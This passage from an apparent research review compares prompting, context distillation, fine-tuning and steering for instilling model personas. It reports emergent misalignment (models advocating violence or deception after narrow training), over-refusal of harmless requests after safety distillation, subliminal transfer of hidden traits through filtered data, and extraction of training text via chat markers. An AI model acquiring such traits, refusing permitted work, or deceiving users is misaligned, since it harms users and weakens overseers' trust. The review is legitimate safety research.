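An assistant may lose its character when it uses tools, even if nobody asks it to. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* (2026) tested ten of the released personas in chat and in a simulated agent task that ended with sending an email. The same classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 in chat but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. With distillation alone, it scored 0.18 to 0.26 on the emails, so introspection helped here as well.

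The post's chat scores come from ordinary first replies, with nothing to pull the model out of character. The post presents them as a reproduction, and they are close to the figures that Maiya and colleagues reported for the second reply. They confirm that the released models show their personas in chat, but they do not replicate either robustness test.

The drop in the emails is not necessarily a failure. The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may miss a persona in an email. The assistant may also be right to leave sarcasm out of an email to someone's landlord. The post did not test a system prompt on the same task, so training may still work better than a prompt.

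Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, measured decisions instead of tone. They wanted four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to prefer a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, but still take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt, and the student trained on-policy with reverse KL. This method is much closer to context distillation than that of Maiya and colleagues.

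When the models chose from a menu of gambles, a format absent from the character training, the Gemma students nearly matched their prompted teachers, but the Qwen students improved much less. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by having the model act through a tool call or make the decision within a larger task. In these new formats, the best Qwen students made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, more often than their prompted teachers. Qwen models trained directly on the menu format made that choice 46% to 57% of the time. Gemma models trained on the menu format, however, did as well as the character-trained ones or better.

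A trained disposition can therefore carry over to agent tasks, at least when it concerns the model's choices rather than its tone. The Qwen figures are for the best of 12 constitutions, so an average one would probably do worse. Dhoot and colleagues also did not test what happens when a user tells the model to take more risks.

### Should the model give in?

A stable character matters most where a user could be harmed if the model loses it. *The Assistant Axis* found that models drifted from their character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but hardly at all in coding or writing. The simulated users were not trying to break the character, so a model could drift in the same way with a real person in distress. Stability also matters for preventing misuse. If a user can turn off a model's caution with one sentence, the caution offers little protection against someone who wants to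 misuse the model.

The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the aim of character training as a stable base persona underneath every conversation. Prompts can still add to that persona. For example, a company could train honesty and caution into the weights and set the tone with a system prompt.

Developers make mistakes, and a prompt is easier to correct than trained weights, which is one reason to keep a model adjustable. Training can also make a bad character stable, as it did with the misaligned persona. The historical personas had a milder problem, because the training that made them firmer also made them defend false beliefs when a user correctly objected.

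A model trained to keep its persona can still give in to a user on facts. Baines and colleagues trained a control version of Llama-3.1-8B with a constitution that told it not to change any of the five traits, but it became more likely to apologize when a user wrongly accused it of a mistake. The increase was almost as large as after training it to be more agreeable.

Adapters offer a compromise because an operator can scale them up or down without retraining, but a user cannot do so through the chat. Baines and colleagues also reversed a trait with a negative scaling factor and combined several traits by adding their adapters together. At high settings the models lost accuracy on MMLU, though larger models lost much less.

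A model should nearly always change its tone when the user asks. If someone asks a sarcastic assistant for serious help with a funeral speech, the answer should be serious. The model usually should not drop honesty or caution about dangerous requests, even if asked. The test by Maiya and colleagues rewards persistence in both cases, so a sarcastic model scores higher for ignoring the user's request.

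A more useful evaluation would separately measure how well the persona lasts when no user objects and how readily the model drops it when a user has good reason to ask.

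## How far does the new behavior spread, and what does it damage?

A trained behavior can carry over to new situations. The training can also weaken unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, or introduce related traits. For example, an assistant trained to be sarcastic may start to show contempt for its users. An engineer usually wants the sarcasm to spread without the contempt or the weaker arithmetic, so it makes sense to measure the three separately.

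No study appears to have compared how far the same behavior spreads under context distillation, steering vectors and supervised fine-tuning. The available studies mostly compare two approaches at a time, and many concern facts or harmful behavior, which may spread differently from a persona.

### Stated scope and inferred scope

A prompt can state where a behavior applies. Given the prompt "Be sarcastic about kitchen appliances, but never in an emergency", a model can apply those instructions to a request it has never seen. A hundred sarcastic replies about toasters contain no such statement, so how widely a model trained on them becomes sarcastic depends on its earlier training and on which interpretation of the replies requires the smallest change to its weights. The same is true of a student in context distillation, since only the teacher is given the prompt.

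Fine-tuning can spread a behavior to new tasks but only within subjects related to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make money quickly or what to do when bored on a road trip. But 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were harmful when the user wanted to make money in the maritime industry.

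The format of a request can limit the behavior too. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful replies. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to put its answer in a Python template. After they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful replies, code-related cues could still bring out the bad behavior. Testing a changed model only on plain chat questions can therefore miss much of what it has learned.

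### Facts in the context and in the weights

The most direct comparison between putting material in a prompt and training the same material into the weights concerns facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of documents, either in its context or as fine-tuning data. They then asked it questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear there in the same form.

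One dataset described invented celebrities. Each document gave the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington directed a certain film", and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the documents in its context, the model answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. It tended to choose wrong names that it had been trained to write after a description.

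Fine-tuning did better in other tests, but still worse than putting the documents in the context. In one test, the model read that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did somewhat better than chance, and models with the documents in context did much better. With a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with invented names, putting the documents in context had a moderate advantage. The fine-tuned model could sometimes reverse a fact from this set, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. When the documents contained only one fact about a category, having them in context helped very little.

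Lampinen and colleagues also closed most of the gap by having a model generate rephrasings of the documents and conclusions from them, then adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning then often did better than having the documents in the context. This is close to context distillation, since a model generates the conclusions with the material in its context, and training moves them into the weights. The result may also help explain why training on a prompted model's replies works better than training on the text of the prompt, since the replies already show the prompt applied to particular cases.

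Learning from the context does not always work better than fine-tuning, though. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters artificial languages, made up of strings of symbols that followed invented grammar rules. A model passed the test if it gave valid new strings a higher probability than similar strings that broke the rules. Fine-tuning on a set of examples generally led to better results on new strings from the same language than putting those examples in the context. The two methods did equally well on languages with different rules, and both succeeded only if the new language was close to the original.

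The results probably differ because the questions about celebrities and troffs require reasoning about text, which a model does well when the text is in its prompt. The artificial languages have no meaning to reason about, so the model can only pick up a pattern. A disposition probably involves both reasoning and pattern learning. A model can reason about what "be cautious" implies for a new request, whereas the tone of a hundred sarcastic replies is closer to a pattern. Neither study tested a disposition, so we can only guess how their results apply to one.

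### Caution that spread too far

Researchers have measured how far the behavior from a safety prompt spreads, and distilling such a prompt has a well-known failure. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, describes using context distillation for safety. Meta put a safety prompt such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of requests designed to provoke harmful answers. It then removed the safety prompt and fine-tuned the model on the answers it had given. (Strictly speaking, this is SFT on a prompted model's replies.) For some requests, Meta used a more specific prompt that set out what an answer should contain, such as a correction of any false claim followed by evidence.

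Some of the distilled model's answers were vague. When a user asked whether an elephant represents the Republican Party because its members are "fat and lazy", the model without distillation explained that the symbol came from a cartoonist, Thomas Nast. The distilled model warned against stereotypes but didn't explain where the symbol came from. It also refused some harmless questions.

Meta limited the damage in two ways. It applied context distillation only to provocative requests, because using it on ordinary ones made the model less helpful. It also scored each distilled answer and the original with a reward model, which rates replies according to human preferences, and kept the distilled answer only if its safety score was higher. This comparison was useful because distillation helped most where the original answer was bad and could make a good answer worse.

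*Llama 2* gives examples of these errors but not their frequency. Its figures for false refusals measure the effect of adding more safety data of all kinds. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. On 210 harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate rose from 15% to 27% as the share of safety data grew.

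*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT on a model's own safety-prompted answers with on-policy distillation from a safety-prompted teacher, using newer models. Averaged over five models, the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer fell from 54% to 17% with SFT and to 12% with on-policy distillation. The table shows the side effects on refusals of harmless requests from the WildBenign set and on average accuracy in mathematics, science and programming (all in percent).

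| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, SFT | Refusals, on-policy | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, SFT | Reasoning, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 24.4 | 7.6 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 7.6 | 20.8 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 14.9 | 11.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.5 | 27.0 | 8.7 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.5 | 14.6 | 8.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

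On-policy distillation and SFT both made every model refuse many more harmless requests. The increase was smaller with on-policy distillation in four of the five models, but Qwen3-1.7B refused nearly three times as many after on-policy distillation as after SFT. Reasoning scores fell by an average of 0.4 points after on-policy distillation and 3.5 after SFT, which fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting.

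The two methods differ in their prompts as well as their training text. In the on-policy version, the teacher also had a prompt telling it to be helpful with harmless requests, and Fu and colleagues had chosen its safety prompt from 30 candidates based on how often each turned unsafe answers into safe ones. They don't report how often the prompted model itself refused the harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the students copied their excessive caution from it or developed it themselves.

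The caution carried over to new kinds of attack, but unevenly. When an attacker forced Qwen3-1.7B to begin its answer with harmful text, the attack succeeded 37.3% of the time on the original model, 3.8% after SFT and never after on-policy distillation. Against an attacker that kept revising its request based on the model's answers, on-policy distillation did worse than SFT on three of the five models.

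The wording of refusals may partly explain why caution spreads to harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this with ordinary safety fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. Some training answers contained only a statement of refusal, some only an explanation of what was wrong with the request, and some both. After training on 256 bare refusals, the model answered 48% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, and after training on 2,048, it answered 16%. After training on up to 1,024 explanations alone, it answered 71% to 75% of the harmless requests and at most 6% of the harmful ones.

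Explanations combined with refusal statements did not have this benefit: the model answered only 36% to 39% of the harmless requests. A stock refusal is probably easy to learn and overuse because it fits any request with an alarming word in it, whereas an explanation has to address the particular request.

A student doesn't always inherit its teacher's excesses. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher model steered toward safety refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. As intended, the students distilled from it did not refuse too often in any of the four models tested.

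### When narrow training makes a model broadly bad

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of unwanted spread. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, and even with harmless-looking data such as unpopular tastes in music.

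Most studies measure it by asking a model eight open-ended questions and counting the bad answers. Domingues and colleagues instead used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets. For each behavior, they calculated

Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

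which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. If a model was deceptive in 60% of its answers before training and 80% after it, Δ is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. The table shows averages over the datasets. "Ability" combines tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Δ, all behaviors | Δ, deception | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent replies (points) |
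|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The largest model was the second most affected, so size did not protect the models. The two newest were the least affected, but this may not mean that newer models are safer. In Qwen3.8-27B, the LoRA adapters could not reach the parts of most layers that pass information between tokens, so the training may have had little effect.

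Damage to the model does not fully explain the bad behavior. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability as Ministral but changed its behavior much less, and Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but its behavior changed only moderately. For 12 of the datasets, models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed. Lost ability may still explain some of Ministral's large shift. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

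The usual eight questions can miss a change. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced no bad answers to them but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematical answers also produced no bad answers to the eight questions but shifted deception by 0.31. Someone checking a newly sarcastic assistant for side effects would likewise need to test several specific behaviors.

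### Does a prompt spread in the same way?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting in four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. One version of each model had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Another had a system prompt telling it to be evil, and a third had eight examples of evil answers in its context. All of them answered 2,000 requests from real users, and a judge model scored how evil the answers were, from 0 to 100.

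The researchers also measured how far each request was from the insecure-code data. They compared the original model's activations for the request with its average activations for the training prompts. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

| | Average evil score | Correlation between distance and evil score |
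|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples in the context | 17.5 | +0.43 |

After fine-tuning, the models were more evil on requests that resembled the training data than on distant ones. With the evil prompt, distance made no consistent difference, with a correlation of −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. This is roughly what one would expect if the scope of a behavior is explicit in a prompt but has to be inferred from training examples.

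The comparison has an important weakness because the prompts did not contain the insecure code, so the models did not get the same material in both forms. The evil prompt asked for evil everywhere, so it is unsurprising that its effect did not center on programming. A fairer test would put the insecure code in the context. Li and colleagues also did not test steering.

The correlation after fine-tuning also looks somewhat stronger than it is, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similar requests and reported the layer with the best result. But the pattern held in all 12 combinations of model and dataset in their main experiment, with an average correlation of −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well-behaved its answers would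 be afterward.

Format also affects how far the behavior spreads here. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by turning bad medical advice into a programming exercise with the same content, cut the rate of bad answers by an average of 52.5%. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could also change how evil the answer was, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question. How broadly a model generalizes from examples can thus depend on details a person would ignore.

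### Predicting the change with persona vectors

Distance from the training data indicates where a behavior will appear but not which related traits will come with it. Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors that can help identify those traits. They fine-tuned models on datasets that produced unwanted traits, including one of wrong answers to grade-school math problems. Although nothing in that dataset was malicious, models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. The shift in a model's activations along each vector correlated strongly with the change in the corresponding trait.

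More usefully, they could predict these changes before training. For each training question uᵢ, they compared the reply in the dataset, yᵢ, with the reply the model would have written itself, yᵢ′. With a for the average activations over a reply and v̄ for the persona vector scaled to length 1, the *projection difference* of a dataset of n examples is

(1/n) · Σ [a(uᵢ, yᵢ) − a(uᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v̄.

In the two-activation example, the sarcasm vector points along the first axis, so v̄ is (1, 0). If the replies in the dataset average (3, 2) and the model's own replies average (1, 4), the difference along that axis is 2, and training should make the model more sarcastic. If the model's own replies already averaged 3 on that axis, the difference would be 0, and training should make it little or no more sarcastic. The same dataset can therefore be risky for one model and harmless for another.

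Chen and colleagues also used the measure to flag individual examples in a large collection of real conversations. Models trained on the examples with the highest projection difference for a trait showed more of that trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest usually showed less. This worked even after another model had filtered out the replies that openly showed the trait.

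Before training on a set of sarcastic replies, an engineer could check them this way against vectors for contempt and dishonesty. But the method detects only traits that someone thought to compute a vector for.

### Steering during training

A persona vector can also prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait. *Preventative steering* adds the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with a prompt instead of a vector.

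Chen and colleagues found that preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector during training, largely kept models from picking up evil, sycophancy and hallucination from bad data, with little or no loss on MMLU. Subtracting the vector after training also removed the traits but lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering also did no harm in a preliminary test with good data, in which they trained a model on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector. The model learned the medical material as well as it did without steering. It scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 before training and 68.8 after the same training without steering.

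MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points across steering strengths, and coherence stayed stable, which supports the original claim. But the method only partly suppressed the traits. After training on data full of hallucinations, the models still scored between 70% and 95% for hallucination at the highest strength. Chen and colleagues had eliminated the evil trait at the same strength with different data, so the method's effectiveness seems to depend on the trait and the dataset.

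Refusals changed much more than hallucination did. The table shows how often attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded after training on the hallucination data.

| Attack success on HarmBench (%) | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Much of this apparently large safety benefit probably consists of undoing damage from the training data. Without steering, the same models gave in to only 8%, 20% and 48% of the attempts when trained on sycophancy data. Learning to make up an answer to every question may also teach a model to answer questions it should refuse.

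With the sycophancy vector, the effects were smaller and inconsistent. In Qwen2.5-14B, success on HarmBench did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests in another test rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise. Their results are still a good reason to test refusals separately when training with a vector.

Steering after training can partly reverse emergent misalignment in a larger model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it toward honesty, with a vector computed from the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. The model's score on a test of honesty rose from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, above the original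 model's 56.3%. It still gave many misaligned answers, so dishonesty was evidently only part of what it had learned from fine-tuning.

Removing a misalignment direction can increase misalignment if the direction was computed from a model trained on different data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the direction computed from that model cut the rate to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction computed from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

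## What traces of the prompt does the changed model keep?

A company that trains its system prompt into a model usually wants the behavior without the text. But the changed model may also keep unintended traces of the prompt, called prompt artifacts. Some are easy to notice, such as a reply that mentions instructions the user never gave. Others show only in the model's activations or token probabilities. A trait can also pass to the changed model through training text that seems unrelated to it.

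### Mentions of an absent prompt

A prompted model sometimes mentions its prompt. If a teacher model prompted to be sarcastic writes, "As instructed, I will now mock your question," a student trained on this reply learns to mention instructions it hasn't been given.

*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with Qwen3-8B. The model had to propose a research idea based on several related papers. To get better proposals for training, the researchers also gave it an outline of the idea that a real paper had developed from the same sources, along with a list of criteria for a good proposal. They wanted to fine-tune the model on these proposals without the outline, so they compared six ways to keep the proposals from mentioning it. The table shows the results for 50 proposals per method.

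| Safeguard | Proposals that mention the outline | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.6% |
| Present the outline as the model's own expertise | 0% | 100% |
| Reduce the outline to single keywords | 0% | 52.2% |
| Turn the outline into a list of desired qualities | 4% | 100% |
| Let the model write first, then revise using the outline | 4% | 100% |
| Have the model explore, reflect and refine | 4% | 95.5% |
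| Give only the relative weight of the criteria | 2% | 70.1% |

Without a safeguard, every proposal mentioned the outline. Presenting the outline as the model's own expertise stopped this without lowering quality, while reducing it to keywords made the proposals much worse. The 4% rates for revising and for exploring were false alarms, because those proposals only used the word "criterion" in its ordinary sense. With 50 proposals on just ten problems, though, the true rate could be several percent even where the count was zero.

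The 100% figure probably overstates the danger for a persona. A model is much more likely to cite an outline full of criteria than an instruction like "be sarcastic". Also, Chen and colleagues counted mentions in the training text rather than in a trained student's replies.

Their examples also contain a subtler trace. Another version of the model, trained on proposals that GPT-5.4-mini had written with the outline, opened its reasoning with phrases such as "I began from the observation that", like an author looking back on a finished paper. The untrained model opened with "Okay, let me try to work through this." The change of tone may well come from the outline, which described a finished paper. A search for words like "outline" or "criteria" would not detect it.

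In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own solutions to math questions, written with a relevant document in context. The prompt told the model not to mention the document. The researchers then dropped every question that referred to a "document", "passage" or "text", and every solution that mentioned the document. They call these filters essential but report no comparison without them, so it is unclear how much the filters contributed.

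A reply can also depend on the prompt without mentioning it. Suppose the sarcastic assistant's prompt says the user is a plumber, and the teacher jokes about leaking pipes. A filter for mentions of the prompt won't catch this reply, but training on it teaches the student to make plumbing jokes to everyone.

Stein and colleagues believe that something like this happened in their experiment. In their full method, the model solved each question eight times with the document. They then trained it on the solutions that gave the majority answer, skipping questions where fewer than four answers agreed. The trained model solved 62% of the test questions without the document, 6 points fewer than with it. When they removed the agreement check, the model solved 54% without the document and 72% with it. They think this model had learned a style of reasoning that works only if it can look things up again.

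That is plausible, but the check also removes wrong solutions, which could explain part of the gain. The test had only 50 questions, so the 8-point difference is only four questions. The check needs a final answer to compare, which a sarcastic reply doesn't have. For a persona, an engineer would have to read a sample of the replies and look for jokes that make sense only to someone who has seen the prompt.

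### Recited principles and training text

A model trained on a set of principles may also recite them. Maiya and colleagues trained a version of Llama to be nonchalant. In a biography of itself, the model claimed to embody "eight guiding principles", beginning with an "Easy-going Nature".

The model still had the constitution in its system prompt when it wrote this, as it did for all the introspection transcripts, so the passage doesn't show that it could recall the constitution from memory. Maiya and colleagues deliberately included such biographies in the training data because they describe the persona in a way that ordinary replies do not. A model trained on thousands of them can probably list its principles when a user asks, which is a problem if the company considers those principles confidential.

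The researchers were more careful in the first stage of training. The teacher's private reasoning always began with a sentence they had written about matching its character traits. They left this reasoning out of the training data, so the student was trained only on the final answers.

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a much longer text, a document about its character and values that was not in its context. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text came from a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said such reconstructions were mostly faithful but not always accurate. Because Anthropic had trained the model on the document, the case doesn't show that a student can recite a prompt that only its teacher saw.

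Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered training text more systematically. Chat software puts special markers around each turn of a conversation, and these markers usually first appear late in training, when a model is trained to be an assistant. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, only the markers that open a user's turn. The model generated a user's question and an answer. The researchers compared these texts with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning.

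Many of the texts were close copies of training examples, but a letter-by-letter comparison missed most of them. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice problem with the same question, answer and explanation but different wrong options. The letter-by-letter similarity was 0.70, below the usual 0.9 threshold for memorized text. Comparing the texts by meaning, using a model that turns them into vectors, gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching letters undercounts the recoverable text by at least a factor of ten. But they set the threshold for similar meaning by hand, and a new problem of a familiar type might also pass it.

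The attacker must control the markers, which providers of closed models normally don't allow. But a company that fine-tunes an open model on prompted replies and publishes the weights should assume that strangers can recover something close to those replies. If a reply quotes the system prompt, they may recover the quotation too.

### A love of cats in a list of numbers

Training text can pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a teacher model with a system prompt such as "You love owls" writes lists of numbers, and a student model that trains only on these numbers also starts to prefer owls.

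Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation so far in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt that began "You love cats." They discarded any of its outputs that weren't plain lists of numbers, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove lists with any conceivable link to cats, such as those containing 9 (for a cat's nine lives) or the character codes that spell "cat". The student, the same model without the prompt, trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, it named the cat 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training.

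Whole personas can spread this way too. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to be a pirate, a student introduced itself as Captain Jack. Another student, whose teacher had a haiku-loving persona, answered a request to describe a river with a three-line poem.

Blank and colleagues explain this with two vectors. Let h₀ be the activations of the original model, h₁ those of the trained student, and x a request for numbers. The teacher vector is the average change that the prompt causes in the original model:

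v_teacher = average of [h₀(cat prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x)].

The student vector is the average change that training causes, with the same neutral prompt both times:

v_student = average of [h₁(neutral prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x)].

They measured both at the point where the assistant's reply begins. Suppose the original model has the activations (1, 2) with the neutral prompt and (4, 2) with the cat prompt, and the student has (2, 2.5). Subtracting (1, 2) from the other two gives a teacher vector of (3, 0) and a student vector of (1, 0.5). Their cosine similarity, which ignores length, is 0.89, so training moved the activations in nearly the same direction as the cat prompt did, but not as far.

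In the real models, this similarity rose steadily during training. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, it stayed at about 0.1. Vectors for different traits share a component because they all come from requests for numbers. After the researchers subtracted this component, each student vector still matched the teacher vector for its own trait and had little similarity to those for other traits.

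### Removing and adding the direction

A similar direction does not prove that the direction causes the behavior, so Blank and colleagues intervened at both ends of the process.

They first changed how the teacher wrote the numbers. When they kept the cat prompt but removed the teacher vector from the activations, students trained on the resulting numbers showed almost no preference for cats. When they dropped the prompt and steered the model with the teacher vector instead, students learned to prefer cats.

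Replacing the finished student's activations along the student vector with those of the original model removed more than half of the student's preference for cats. Adding the student vector to the original model made it prefer cats without any training.

The vector explains only part of the preference. In Qwen, adding it produced a weaker preference than training did, and removing it left some of the preference in place. Another test suggests that one direction can carry some of the prompt's effect. The model predicted the teacher's numbers better with the cat prompt in its context than without it. Adding the teacher vector at a single position, with no prompt, gave about 32% of that improvement, which is a lot for one direction at one token.

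The explanation also predicts which traits will spread. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly the teacher vector changed the original model's favorite animal, and how often a student trained on numbers named that animal. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.752 in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering had no effect, and the students didn't learn the preference either. Peacocks were an exception. Steering worked well for them, but the student hadn't learned the preference after the usual two passes through the data, though it had after ten. The researchers found the same general pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

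If this holds for other prompts, the parts a steering vector copies well are also the most likely to spread unnoticed. A general tone would be a greater risk than an instruction to write exactly three sections.

### Why the teacher has to be the same model

Subliminal learning failed whenever the student and teacher were different models. The table shows how often students named the target animal before and after training on numbers that another model generated.

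| Teacher and student | Cat, before / after | Dog, before / after | Tiger, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B teaches Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% / 1.2% | 10.1% / 5.2% | 8.4% / 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B teaches OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% / 1.7% | 11.9% / 13.2% | 11.3% / 6.2% |

When Qwen2.5-7B taught another copy of itself, the student's preference for cats rose by 65.7 points. The preference changed by only −3.7 to +0.7 points when the students were the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, so sharing a model family was not enough for it to transfer.

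Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector affects a model's output in two ways. It makes the model talk about cats, which any reader or model would recognize. It also shifts the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including digits, in ways that depend on that model's weights. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the pattern of digits. A student with the same weights can reproduce this pattern most easily by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also makes it express a love of cats. In a different model, the same pattern of digits has no connection to cats.

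The researchers also steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those vectors too, although their behavior showed no recognizable trait. A student can therefore pick up changes from its teacher that no test of its behavior would reveal.

### What a filter can and cannot remove

A student model may learn a trait even if every mention of it is removed from the training replies. Suppose the sarcastic assistant's prompt also includes a sentence saying that it adores one brand of toaster. The company wants to keep the sarcasm but not the advertising, so it deletes every reply that mentions toasters. The student may still learn to favor the brand from the remaining replies. It is safer to delete the toaster sentence from the prompt before the teacher writes any replies.

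Numbers are an extreme case, but Blank and colleagues also found the effect in computer code and in ordinary text. In one experiment, they prompted Llama-3.1-8B to love tigers and had it paraphrase a standard set of instructions and answers. They filtered out anything related to tigers, but student models trained on the paraphrases still came to prefer tigers.

The effect required the teacher and student to be the same model, and it depended on how the student was trained. It appeared with LoRA adapters, but when the researchers trained all the weights in Qwen, Llama and OLMo, none of the three learned the preference.

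The effect also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into changes of the weights. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same step size, so a weight with a slope of 10 moves a thousand times as far as one with a slope of 0.01. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent slopes, so both weights move about equally far. The signal pushing the student toward the teacher vector is weak but consistent, and with plain gradient descent, a small share of adapter weights with very large slopes drowned it out. Holding back the tenth of the weights with the largest slopes was enough to restore the effect. Other researchers report subliminal learning with carefully tuned plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

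Unfortunately, the usual way to make a prompt permanent meets these conditions. In context distillation, the teacher is typically the same model as the student, and engineers often train a LoRA adapter with Adam. Maiya and colleagues even cite subliminal learning as a reason to train each model on its own descriptions of itself.

Training all the student's weights does not reliably prevent it from picking up a trait either, apparently because a strong enough trait can still be passed on. Blank and colleagues steered the teacher directly with vectors for traits such as pirate speech or a Shakespearean style, often much more strongly than a prompt would. Students then picked up the traits from the teacher's numbers even when all their weights could change, though less often than when only an adapter was trained.

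It is less clear how much this matters for larger models, because all these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The effect was also much weaker in Gemma-3-4B than in Qwen. An engineer worried about a hidden trait could use a teacher from another model family, but the trained model would then copy that teacher's version of the persona.

### Reading the training from activations

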